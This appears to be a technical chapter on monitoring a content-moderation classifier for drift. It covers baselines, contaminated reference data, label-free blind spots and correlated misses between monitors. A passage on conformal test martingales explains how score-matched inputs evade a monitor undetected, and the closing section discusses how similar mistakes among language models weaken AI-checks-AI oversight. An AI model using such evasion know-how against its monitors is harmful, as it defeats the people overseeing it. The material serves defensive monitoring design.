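ATC takes the least effort to try, and Detectron is the hardest to run if privacy rules prevent the team from keeping training data. If the classifier is a hosted service, the team usually cannot use D3M or CALD, but it can use ATC if the service returns scores. An error estimator works with any classifier if the team has enough labelled mistakes.

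A wrong guess about M can cause either needless alarms or false reassurance. If football messages look difficult but the classifier handles them correctly, the team will raise an alarm and waste some labels. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose fraudsters start to send 100 messages a day in a new style, and each gets a calibrated score of 0.001. Confidence-based estimation would add only 0.1 to the estimated daily misses, while the true number would rise from about two to about 102. ATC would count the messages as correct, and an error estimator trained on older fraud would have no basis for selecting them.

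The error in an estimate can also grow over time as the data shift. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) derives a bound that allows this growth to be linear. Its method requests labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain, starting with the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty. This makes good use of a small labelling budget, but it could miss the new fraud messages if their low scores make them look certain. The platform should therefore spend part of its budget on labelling randomly chosen unflagged messages.

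## Updating the baseline without absorbing the change

Every baseline goes out of date. The platform opens in a new country or users pick up new slang, and a flag rate of 2% no longer describes normal operation. A team that never updates the baseline keeps getting alarms about changes it has already investigated, but if the baseline updates automatically, a slow rise in fraud can become part of what counts as normal.

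### Fixed, growing and sliding references

In their survey, Hinder and colleagues describe three main ways to choose the reference data. A *fixed* reference stays the same until the team resets it. A *growing* reference keeps its start date and adds each new day. A *sliding* reference, such as the previous 30 days, has a constant length and moves with the stream.

Suppose the platform's flag rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, so that it doubles from 2% to 4% in 100 days. With a sliding reference, the team compares each day with the average of the previous 30. Those days lie 15.5 days in the past on average, so the gap settles at 15.5 × 0.02, or 0.31 points. That is about one standard error, and it stays at 0.31 points however high the flag rate climbs. The table shows when the expected flag rate would pass an upper limit three standard errors above each reference:

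| Reference | Gap on day 100 | Expected rate passes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2% | 2.0 points | Day 47 |
| Growing, starting with 30 normal days | 1.2 points | Day 85 |
| Sliding, previous 30 days | 0.31 points | Never |

Chance variation makes the first alarm come earlier. With the fixed baseline, whose upper limit is 2.94%, the chance of at least one alarm reaches 50% by about day 23, and by day 100 almost every day triggers one. The sliding reference produces about two alarms over the 100 days. Each falls between normal-looking days, so the team could easily dismiss it as false.

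A sliding reference also absorbs sudden changes. If a fraud wave raises the flag rate from 2% to 3% overnight, the reference reaches 3% after 30 days and the gap disappears, so a team that missed the early alarms gets no more. When the wave ends, the return to the normal 2% rate has about a 35% chance of triggering an alarm on the first day.

The length of the current window matters as much as the choice of reference. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows are better for detecting sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. In the slow-rise example, comparing the last 30 days with the 30 days before them gives a gap of 0.6 points, with a standard error of only about 0.1. A CUSUM, which adds up the daily gaps, would also typically raise an alarm within about a month.

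The size of the gap also depends on which windows are compared. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) simulate a measurement whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10. If a monitor splits this period in half, the two halves average about 2.5 and 7.5, so the measured change is half the real one. They conclude that an alarm is evidence of a difference between the chosen windows, and that teams can seldom verify when the underlying change happened.

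Some detectors use an adaptive window, which grows until they find a change and then drops the older data. This is useful for retraining a model on recent examples, but a monitor that did this would make a fraud wave its new baseline as soon as it detected the wave.

Some disease surveillance methods compromise by leaving a gap between the sliding reference and the day under test. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for two widely used methods, C1 and C2. C1 compares today's count with the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days. C2 also uses seven days but skips the two days just before today. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls the skipped days a guard band.

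Suppose the platform has 44, 36, 34, 46, 40, 37 and 43 flags on seven normal days, then 50, 55 and 60 as a fraud wave builds. On the last day, the C1 reference includes the 50 and the 55, which raise its mean and standard deviation. Its limit of three standard deviations above the mean is 65.7 flags, so there is no alarm. The C2 reference contains only the normal days, and its limit is 53.5, so 60 flags trigger an alarm.

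A two-day guard band is too short for detecting a slow rise. With a 30-day reference and a 30-day guard band, the gap in the earlier example would be 0.91 points instead of 0.31. Seven-day references are also very noisy. Even if daily counts are normally distributed and nothing changes, C1 and C2 falsely signal a rise on roughly one day in 65. They therefore suit new data streams with little history better than established ones.

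### Choosing a window that ignores weekly cycles

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove exactly which changes a comparison of two windows averages away. Take any set of inputs, such as all the messages that the classifier flags, and follow its probability over time. If this probability has the same average in both windows, the comparison cannot reveal that it varied within them. With unlimited data, a monitor therefore misses a change if and only if this holds for every set of inputs and every pair of windows that it compares. For a current window of length L that moves continuously, the theorem gives these results:

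| Reference | Patterns that the monitor cannot see |
|---|---|
| Sliding, also of length L and just before the current window | Any pattern that repeats exactly every L days |
| Fixed | Patterns that repeat every L days after the reference period and have the same average as the reference |
| Growing | None that continue after the initial reference period |

A team can choose L to match a cycle it wants to ignore. On the platform, any seven consecutive days contain five weekdays at 2.2% and two weekend days at 1.5%, so their average is always 2.0%. A seven-day current window therefore cancels the cycle, but a fixed reference must also cover whole weeks. A growing reference often ends partway through a week, so a small effect of the cycle remains, though it shrinks as the reference gets longer.

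Hinder and colleagues applied the rule to pressure measurements from a water distribution network, where both leaks and the daily and weekly patterns of water use change the data distribution. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly the leak when it used one-week windows. They reported no detection rates for this single demonstration, but their simulations agreed with the theorem in 24 of 25 combinations of data stream and window scheme.

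The rule applies to any statistical test, so a more sensitive one will not recover a pattern that the windows have averaged away. For example, if harmful messages moved from weekdays to weekends while the weekly total stayed the same, week-long windows would hide the move. A second monitor with different windows helps, because a change then goes undetected only if both monitors miss it. The platform could keep its separate daily limits for weekdays and weekends alongside the weekly comparison. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* uses a similar split for disease counts, with one series for weekdays and another for weekends and federal holidays.

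A sliding reference can in principle detect a steady rise, because the rise never repeats. It missed the slow rise in the earlier example only because one day has too few messages for a gap of 0.31 points to stand out. The platform would do better to compare the average of the last seven days with a fixed four-week baseline. If the only other variation came from chance in the counts, the upper limit would be 2.35%, and the slow rise would pass it on about day 21. If normal weeks also differ from each other, the limits must be wider.

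A fixed reference also takes less computation than a sliding one. Pullu and colleagues used a sliding reference on one data set but chose a fixed one for the much larger Trendyol table, partly because the reduction was substantial.

### Delaying updates until the data look normal

Updating a short baseline with more data can make the limits more accurate. Zago and Capizzi, in *Cautious learning*, describe the choice of whether to update as a trade-off between bias and variance. Fixed estimates need a lot of initial data, while estimates that keep updating take in data from small changes that the chart has not yet detected.

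Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, proposed delaying each update until there is some evidence that the process is normal. Let d be the number of values since the last update, and let z be each value's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. The chart updates its baseline only when

Σ z² < A × d − B

where the sum covers the d new values. Capizzi and Masarotto suggested A = 1.5 and B = 50. If nothing has changed, z² averages about 1, so the left side grows by 1 a day and the right side by 1.5. The right side overtakes after about 100 days. After a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, z² averages 1.25 and the update takes about 200 days. If the shift is larger than about 0.7 standard deviations, the left side grows faster than the right, and no update is expected.

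The delay is often too short for small shifts. In *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) simulated charts with a baseline of 50 values and a shift of half a standard deviation. More than 60% of the Shewhart charts updated their baseline with shifted data before raising an alarm.

Surprisingly, updating the baseline this way sometimes improved detection. Estimates from 50 baseline values are so uncertain that the limits have to be 3.61 standard deviations from the mean to guarantee few false alarms. With 115 more values, the limits can be tightened to 3.26. Huberts and colleagues show that the limits become more accurate on average even if all 115 values come from a process that has shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation. With 500 or more baseline values, however, updating often made detection slower.

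They also tested the method on 340 measurements of the torque on bolts in truck engines, in which a shift appeared shortly after the 200th. With the original settings, the chart never updated and raised an alarm at the 255th measurement. With settings that allowed faster updates, it raised the alarm at about the 220th.

The platform produces one flag rate a day, so collecting 500 values would take more than 16 months. Cautious updates are therefore reasonable in the first year, while the team is still improving its provisional limits. They are riskier when the flag rate rises slowly, because Huberts and colleagues simulated only sudden shifts of constant size. The researchers also advise against updating after most alarms if the team cannot tell false alarms from real ones.

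### How abnormal inputs weaken a reference set

*Contamination* means that abnormal inputs have got into the reference data, where the monitor treats them as normal. It affects monitors that look for individual strange inputs as well as those that compare rates. Suppose the platform scores each message for strangeness and raises an alarm if the score is in the top 1% of the reference. If 30 of 1,000 reference messages are a new kind of fraud, and all 30 score higher than the normal messages, a new message of the same kind has to outscore about 20 of them to trigger an alarm. Only about a third of the new fraud messages will do so, whereas all of them would with a clean reference.

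Deleting the strangest messages from the reference is a tempting solution, but some of them are normal. Without them, other normal messages look stranger than they are, and false alarms increase. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, instead have people label the 50 strangest reference examples and remove only the confirmed outliers. The table gives their average results on six image data sets, in which 3% of the reference images were outliers and the target false-alarm rate was 1%:

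| Reference data | Detection power compared with no cleaning | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Strangest 3% deleted without labels | 2.79 | 2.7% |
| 50 strangest labelled, confirmed outliers removed | 1.52 | 1.0% |
| Only the normal images among 50 chosen at random | 0 | 0% |
| All outliers removed (not feasible in practice) | 1.55 | 1.0% |

Fifty labels recovered nearly all the lost power. Using the same labels to build a small clean reference failed completely, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 reference images is 1/51, or about 2%, so no result can be significant at the 1% level. The larger reference is better even though it may still contain a few outliers.

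The method depends on a strangeness score that ranks outliers highly, so labelling the strangest messages will miss fraudulent ones that look ordinary. With 5% contamination in the reference, 50 labels were too few to find all the outliers. Power was 1.79 times the uncleaned level, whereas a fully clean reference would have given 1.96 times.

### Monitors that update their own reference data

Some detectors automatically add new inputs to their reference data based on how normal they score those inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested two such designs on images, text and documents. One collects the inputs that look most abnormal and scores later inputs as more abnormal if they resemble these. The other collects the inputs that look most normal.

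The collection of abnormal inputs failed badly when real outliers were rare and arrived in bursts. More than 90% of its entries were normal. When outliers made up at most 10% of the stream, the detector's AUROC for ranking outliers above normal inputs was on average 0.163 lower than without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. With the collection of normal inputs, which is closer to a self-updating baseline, the loss was only 0.026.

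The failure has two causes. First, the detector adds a fixed share of every batch. If the platform's monitor added the 20 strangest messages each day to its examples of fraud, it would add 20 harmless ones on a day without fraud. Second, each mistake makes others more likely, because harmless messages similar to those 20 then score higher, and the monitor adds some of them too.

Balachandran describes both effects with one equation. If ρ is the share of wrong entries in the collection, the expected share of wrong entries among the next additions is

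q(ρ) = a + bρ

where a is the share of mistakes that would happen with a clean collection, and b measures the feedback. The collection stops getting worse when q(ρ) = ρ, which gives ρ = a/(1 − b) if b is below 1. The measured values of a and b give these predictions:

| Outliers in the stream | a | b | Predicted share of wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
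| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When outliers are rare, nearly all the damage comes from the fixed quota rather than feedback. Feedback matters more when outliers are common, but the detector then makes few initial mistakes for feedback to amplify. For a platform where about 1% of messages are harmful, the first priority is to let the monitor add nothing on days when it finds nothing convincing.

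Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, removes both causes. Before launch, the team sets aside a frozen reserve of normal inputs, and the detector calculates each new input's p-value against this reserve alone. It adds an input to the abnormal collection only if the evidence is strong (a p-value of about 0.006 or less at the paper's settings). There is no quota, and because earlier additions don't affect the decision, one mistake cannot lead to more. In 6,960 simulated streams, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%.

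The remedy makes updating safer but not more useful. WARDEN's collection of abnormal inputs did not improve detection at a given false-positive rate, and adding thousands of truly normal inputs to the other collection changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. The guarantee also holds only if current normal inputs still resemble the reserve. They did in these experiments, but a platform's operators cannot assume they still will a year after launch.

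Leaving everything frozen can also produce too many false positives. When Balachandran set a detector's threshold once, on training data, to give 10% false positives, the actual rate on new normal data was 19.4%. A second method corrects the threshold without labels, using an upper estimate of the share of outliers in the current stream. If at most 10% of inputs are outliers, at least 90 of every 100 are normal, so the detector can flag the 9 with the highest outlier scores. Even if all 9 were normal, the false positive rate would be at most 10%. This method kept the rate below 10% in all 1,695 simulated streams with substantial drift, but it typically detected only about two-thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with labels.

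Balachandran compares two situations to prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the first, there are no outliers, but normal inputs have drifted and more of them get high scores. In the second, normal inputs have not changed, but outliers have arrived whose scores match the top 10% of normal scores. If outliers make up 5% of the stream, the share of inputs above the old threshold is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. The drift in the first situation can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

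A method without labels has to treat the two streams identically. To keep false positives at 10% in the first situation, it can flag only 10 of every 14.5 inputs above the old threshold, so in the second it catches at most 69% of the outliers. With α for the permitted false-positive rate and π for the share of outliers, the limit is

α / (π + α(1 − π))

On the platform, the first situation could be football talk and the second a new kind of fraud. A rule that automatically accepts the football messages into the baseline would also accept the fraud. (Changes that leave the outputs exactly as they were are a separate limit.)

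### Replacing a baseline

The team should therefore require evidence, including labels, before adopting a new baseline. Suppose the platform opens a forum for gamers, and the overall flag rate rises from 2% to 2.5% and stays there. The team could replace the baseline in five steps.

1. **Trigger.** Write down in advance what justifies a new baseline, such as a new version of the classifier, a lasting change with a known cause, or enough data to replace provisional limits. A run of alarms justifies an investigation, not a new baseline. A seasonal change calls for an additional baseline, so that the team can compare one December with the last.

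2. **Labelled audit.** Label 300 flagged messages from the proposed reference period. If the true harmful share is still 1.12% and the gamers' slang has only caused more wrong flags, about 40% of the flagged messages should be harmful. If harmful messages have increased and the classifier's error rates are the same, about 61% should be. As with the first baseline, 300 labels are enough to tell the two apart. Label the 50 strangest messages to look for contamination, and a random sample of unflagged messages to look for new kinds of harm that the classifier misses.

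3. **Overlap period.** Run the old and new baselines side by side for four weeks that were not used to build the new one. At a steady 2.5%, the old upper limit of 2.94% should trigger about three alarms in that time. The new limits, 1.45% and 3.55%, should rarely trigger any. If the new baseline also raises several alarms, the stream has not settled or the limits are too narrow.

4. **Record of versions.** Give each baseline a number, and store the dates of its reference data, the checksum of the classifier, the limits, the audit results and the reason for the replacement. An analyst who later sees the flag rate "return to normal" in June can then check whether the messages changed or the baseline did.

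5. **Retention of the original.** Keep the first baseline and compare every later one with it. Five replacements that each accept a rise of 0.3 points would move the normal rate from 2% to 3.5%, though no single step looked serious. The team can set a limit on the total, such as 0.5 points, beyond which it must carry out a larger audit.

The overlap period matters more when the classifier changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues found on 11 labelled data streams that ordinary models, some of which retrained at fixed intervals, were often more accurate than models designed to adapt when a detector raised an alarm. A platform with enough labels may therefore want to retrain its working classifier regularly, but the outputs of each retrained version are not directly comparable with those of earlier versions.

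During the overlap, the team should run both classifiers on the same messages, so that it does not mistake the effect of the new classifier for a change in the inputs. It should also run the new classifier on the original reference messages to find what the first baseline would have been, which keeps the long-term comparison possible. If privacy rules require the platform to delete those messages, it can keep running the old classifier unchanged and compare its flag rate with the original 2%.

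## Changes that leave the outputs unchanged

The messages can change, or the meaning of "harmful" can change, while a fixed classifier's outputs stay exactly as they were. A monitor of those outputs will then miss the change, even with a clean baseline and unlimited data. This can happen in three ways:

| What changes | Example on the platform | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels of the same inputs (concept drift) | Gambling adverts start to count as harmful | Only labels |
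| The inputs, but only among those that get the same output | A new scam that scores like harmless chat takes the place of some of that chat | Tests on features or raw text, or labels |
| Two groups of inputs, in ways that cancel | Harmful messages increase by half, while better translation halves the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged | Tests on scores, features or groups, or labels |

In the last example, the flag rate is 0.90 × 0.0169 + 0.005 × 0.9831, which is still 2.0%. The moderators might notice, because about 75% of their flags would be correct, up from 51%.

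### New labels for the same inputs

Every label-free monitor computes a number from the messages, such as a flag rate, an average score or a martingale's capital. If a ban on gambling adverts leaves the distribution of the messages unchanged, the distribution of that number also stays the same, whatever happens to the labels. Solozobov (2026) gives this argument in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. The test's power therefore equals its false-alarm rate. A test at the 1% level raises an alarm on 1% of days both before and after the ban, however much data it uses.

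Adding a second fixed model does not help detect a change that leaves the distribution of the inputs the same. Both models compute their answers from the inputs, so they disagree exactly as often as before. This is a reason to doubt Solozobov's suggestion that concept drift or manipulation is a likely cause when several models start to disagree while the features stay stable.

Solozobov also ran a test on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018, with a model trained on the 2008 loans. Flipping the default labels of up to 25% of later loans had no effect on any of four label-free monitors. As Solozobov acknowledges, this only confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitors. A comparison that is more useful in practice added noise to three features. The noise changed the monitors' readings, but the readings were identical whether or not up to 20% of the labels were also flipped. An alarm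 about the inputs therefore doesn't show whether the labels have changed too.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* simulates a change with a more realistic cause. Its classifier uses survey answers from technology workers to predict whether they have sought treatment for a mental-health condition. The researchers fitted equations that generate artificial respondents similar to the real ones. They then weakened the effect of mental-health problems at work on seeking treatment, halving it over 20 steps. This represents workers who still report such problems but increasingly treat themselves.

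Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69, with a low of 0.64 along the way. It fell below the researchers' safety limit of 0.70 when the link had lost about a third of its strength, though the 95% interval over 50 repetitions was wide, from 21% to 44%. Tests on the most important features found no shift, and the other label-free monitors gave no reliable signal either. A check of whether new rows still fitted the main patterns in the old data never raised an alarm. The largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the 22 features passed its alarm threshold at 14 of the 21 steps (including the starting point), but these were all false alarms because the simulation leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The first came while precision was still 0.78, and there was none at two later steps where precision was below 0.70.

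The overall share of people who sought treatment hardly changed either, and a test on it was significant at only one step. A hospital that knew only its monthly total of true cases could therefore miss such a decline, and would need labels matched to individual predictions to detect it.

The researchers also weakened the links between four other influential features and treatment by up to half, and none of these changes pushed precision below the limit for long. A simulation like this can help a team decide before launch which relationships to check with labels.

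### Different inputs with the same outputs

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced every input in a stream without triggering an alarm. The stream consisted of handwritten digits, and the strangeness score was a simple classifier's highest class probability. The experiment replaced each digit with a random choice from the five handwritten letters with the closest scores. The martingale behaved just as it had on the digits, but its capital grew exponentially when the letters were not matched by score.

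A formula separates the part of a change that such a monitor can detect from the part that it cannot. With KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(old inputs, new inputs) = KL(old scores, new scores) + average KL(old inputs with a given score, new inputs with the same score)

The monitor can detect only the first term on the right. Matching the letters to the digits made that term almost zero, but the second term remained large. The experiment shows that a complete change of inputs can go undetected. It doesn't show that this is likely to happen by accident, since ordinary letters were easy to detect. Deliberate evasion is a more realistic concern, because a fraudster who can see the scores could choose messages in the same way.

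Hallberg Szabadváry also proves that the second term disappears if the score is the ratio of the new input density to the old one. The ratio is unknown in advance, but a classifier trained to tell old messages from new ones can estimate it. The team trains this classifier from scratch for each batch, so it has no permanent blind spot of this kind, but it needs enough new examples to learn from.

Some changes that don't show up in the outputs are harmless. In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry predicts one measurement from another that is correlated with it. The strangeness score is the true probability density of the predicted measurement given the other. If both averages move along the line that predicts one from the other, the scores keep the same distribution, however far the averages move. The relationship between the measurements also stays the same, so an ideal predictor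 would remain just as accurate.

### Why estimating accuracy requires assumptions

The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues applies even to a team that knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. By Proposition 1 of their paper, the team can determine the accuracy of any classifier on the new data if and only if the team's assumptions about the shift allow only one possible probability for each label given each new input.

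If only one set of label probabilities is consistent with everything the team knows, the team can calculate the accuracy directly. Suppose instead that two sets, A and B, are both consistent with it but differ for some inputs. A classifier that always gives those inputs the label that is less probable under A than under B has a higher error rate if A is true. The team's data are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one.

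Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to estimate the error rate on new data without labels, though for covariate shift the old data must include all the kinds of input in the new data. The two assumptions can give different estimates. When the platform's flag rate rose to 4%, the estimated error rate was 1.3% assuming label shift, and 2.1% assuming that flagged and unflagged messages were each as likely to be harmful as before.

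Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift. In their example, two classes have overlapping normal distributions, and covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for many classifiers, which is enough to support the conclusion. They state that the error rates differ for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. The two rates are the same if the classes were equally common in the old data and the classifier divides them at the midpoint.

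Every method that estimates accuracy from confidence therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not. If gambling adverts start to count as harmful, for example, the classifier makes more errors, but estimates based on its confidence don't change.

### A new kind of harmful message

Suppose a new scam reaches the platform, with about 22 messages a day that take the place of harmless ones. The classifier gives them exactly the same range of scores as harmless messages, so it flags 1% of them. The true harmful rate doubles from 1.12% to 2.25%, but the flag rate is

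0.90 × 0.0112 + 0.01 × 0.9888 = 2.0%

as before. The new messages are part of the 0.9888, because the classifier treats them as harmless.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged per day | 40 | 40 |
| Flags that are correct | 51% | 51% |
| Harmful messages per day | 22 | 45 |
| Harmful messages caught | 90% | 46% |
| Harmful messages missed per day | 2.2 | 24.5 |

The score distribution has not changed either, so storing scores instead of decisions would not help. The moderators would also not notice the change, because they review only flagged messages.

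### How large an audit to run

A labelled audit can reveal the new scam if it includes unflagged messages. In a random sample of 300, the expected number of harmful messages is 0.3 before the scam arrives and 3.7 after. If the team raises an alarm when it finds at least two, the chance of a false alarm is 4.7% and the chance of detecting the scam is 89%. The table gives other options, including for a scam half as large:

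| Unflagged messages labelled | Harmful ones needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection if the true rate doubles | Chance of detection if it rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% | 36% | 15% |
| 300 | 2 | 4.7% | 89% | 61% |
| 600 | 3 | 3.3% | 98% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | over 99% | 91% |

A few hundred labels are enough to detect the change because the share of harmful messages among the unflagged ones rises elevenfold, although the overall rate only doubles. They are too few to measure the damage precisely. If the team finds four harmful messages among 300, the 95% interval for the number missed is about 7 to 66 a day, so the team should label more messages after an alarm.

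The cost of an audit depends on the number of labels, not on the size of the stream. A random sample of 300 is about as informative for a stream of 500 million messages as for one of 2,000. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, argue that labelling is impractical at scale, and calculate that labelling 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day. At their price of 50 labels per dollar, 300 labels would cost $6. Careful judgments about fraud would cost more, but the size of an audit still shouldn't be set as a fixed percentage of the stream.

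Labelling errors matter more when harmful messages are this rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless messages as harmful, a sample of 300 will contain about three false positives even on a normal day, which makes the alarm rule useless. A second reviewer should therefore check every message that the first one marks as harmful.

The team also has to decide how often to repeat the audit. With 300 labels a month, it would get a false alarm about every 21 months. However, if a scam began just after one audit, about 670 of its messages could get past the classifier before the next.

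### Whether the inputs usually change too

Supporters of label-free monitoring can reply that labels seldom change while the inputs stay exactly the same. According to *Time to Retrain?*, unsupervised drift detectors assume that the two often change together. Sethi and Kantardzic call using labels to detect drift "superfluous". They count the inputs in the region where the classifier is unsure, and treat a change in this count as an indirect sign that the labels have changed. On ten data sets, four of them from cybersecurity, their method performed about as well as a detector that had all the labels, and it raised far fewer false alarms than tests on the features.

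Their results support the reply for the kinds of drift they tested. But the count depends only on the inputs, so any drift it correctly detected must have changed the inputs. The count would not change in the scam example, because the new messages have the same scores as the harmless ones they replace.

The reply is plausible when the same cause changes both the inputs and their labels. A new scam usually brings new wording, links and accounts, and a new disease may bring different patients to a hospital. The reply is much less plausible when the cause lies outside the recorded inputs, such as a new law or policy, or a familiar word becoming an insult. It also fails if someone imitates harmless inputs.

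Even when the inputs change, the change may be too small to detect quickly. The new scam makes up only 1.1% of the platform's messages. Even if a feature perfectly separated those messages from the rest, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 14,700 messages, more than a week's worth, to detect the scam. Counting messages that contain the scam's link would be much faster, but the team would have to know about the link first.

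There is little evidence on how often labels change alone. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) tested seven input-only detectors on 11 real data streams. They could measure detection directly on only one stream, the only one with known times of change. Two detectors found all five of its changes, so the inputs probably changed each time. The other five detectors missed at least one, and the detector with the best overall score missed three. These results are for each detector's best settings, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the right answers.

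On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly, for example by the accuracy of a model whose training restarted after each alarm. Detectors that raised more alarms generally scored better on this measure, up to a point. We therefore cannot tell from the benchmark how often real labels change without a change in the inputs. In most of the artificial streams in standard software libraries, only the labels change. Those streams were useless for testing these detectors, so the researchers created two of their own.

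When the platform changes its own policy, it can relabel a random sample of archived messages under the new rules and compare the new labels with the classifier's stored outputs. If the mix of incoming messages has not changed, this gives the new error rates without waiting for new data. For changes that nobody announces, the platform still needs regular audits of unflagged messages.

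## Monitors that share the system's blind spots

The new scam in the earlier example got past the classifier and left the flag rate at 2%. Both failures have the same cause, because the flag rate is calculated from the classifier's own decisions. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of input on which a monitor and the system it monitors both fail. A monitor that does well in general tests can still add little protection if it misses the same inputs as the system.

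### How sharing arises

A monitor shares the most blind spots with the system when it uses the system's own outputs. When the classifier misses a harmful message, that message is counted as harmless in the flag rate, so the monitor is least sensitive to the messages that do the most damage.

A separate monitor can still share some of the classifier's blind spots if the two have parts in common. If the monitor uses the classifier's internal features, it cannot recover any distinction that those features leave out. If the team trains it on the same labelled messages, it learns no more than the classifier did about kinds of harm that the labels never covered. Shared input processing has the same effect. If the translation model turns a Portuguese threat into a joke, the threat is missing from the input of every model that uses the English text.

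The monitor and the classifier may also both lack the context needed to classify a message. "See you outside your office tonight" could come from a friend or from someone the recipient has blocked twice. If both models read only the text, neither can tell these cases apart, however good it is.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. For any pair with the same miss rate m, let J be the share of changes that both miss. The correlation between their misses is

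ρ = (J − m²) / (m(1 − m))

and rearranging gives

J = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability J that both miss a change is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times what it would be if their misses were independent. When the first monitor misses a change, the second also misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%.

The same formula applies to single messages. The platform's classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, about 2.2 a day. A second classifier that also misses 10% would catch about two of those 2.2 if its misses were independent of the first's. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both classifiers would miss the same 5.5% of harmful messages, and the second would catch only about one of the 2.2.

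Monitors that share no parts can still have correlated misses. Suppose 80% of harmful messages are of familiar kinds, which each monitor misses 5% of the time, and 20% are in new slang, which each misses 80% of the time. Each monitor's overall miss rate is again 20%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind, both monitors miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, of harmful messages. In general, if both monitors have the same chance of missing any given input, J equals m² plus the variance of that chance across inputs. Adding more such monitors reduces the joint miss rate slowly. Five of them would all miss 6.6% of harmful messages, compared with 0.03% if their misses were independent across all harmful messages.

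### Independently written programs

The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from software engineering. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, assuming that separately written versions would seldom fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

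Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. In the most extreme case in the published counts, one program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. The second program failed on only 936 of the million tests, so this pair would have had an expected 0.3 joint failures under independence.

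About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as with the slang above. They also hypothesize that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Similarly, the platform's team fixes the problems that its monitor reveals, so the problems that remain could be disproportionately ones the monitor cannot detect.

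The experiment used student-written versions of one small program. It counted a joint failure whenever two versions were both wrong, even if their outputs differed, so comparing the outputs would still have exposed some of these cases. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to criticism from supporters of the method. The original paper had cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that multiple versions are useless. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

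### Language models make similar mistakes

A team might use one language model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of such models overlap. They start from an earlier measure called *error consistency*. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and a₁ and a₂ their accuracies. Independent models would have

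c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is the excess over this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For the two monitors that each miss 20% and jointly miss 12%, c_obs is 0.84, c_exp is 0.68 and k is 0.5. When two monitors are equally accurate, k equals the correlation ρ.

Goel and colleagues extend this to questions with several possible answers. Their measure, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both of their benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

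Training models to follow instructions also seems to increase the overlap. CAPA between a Falcon3 model and a Llama 3.1 model of similar size was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. Question difficulty did not explain the main trend, but errors in the answer key might contribute to it, because two good models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question appear to share a mistake.

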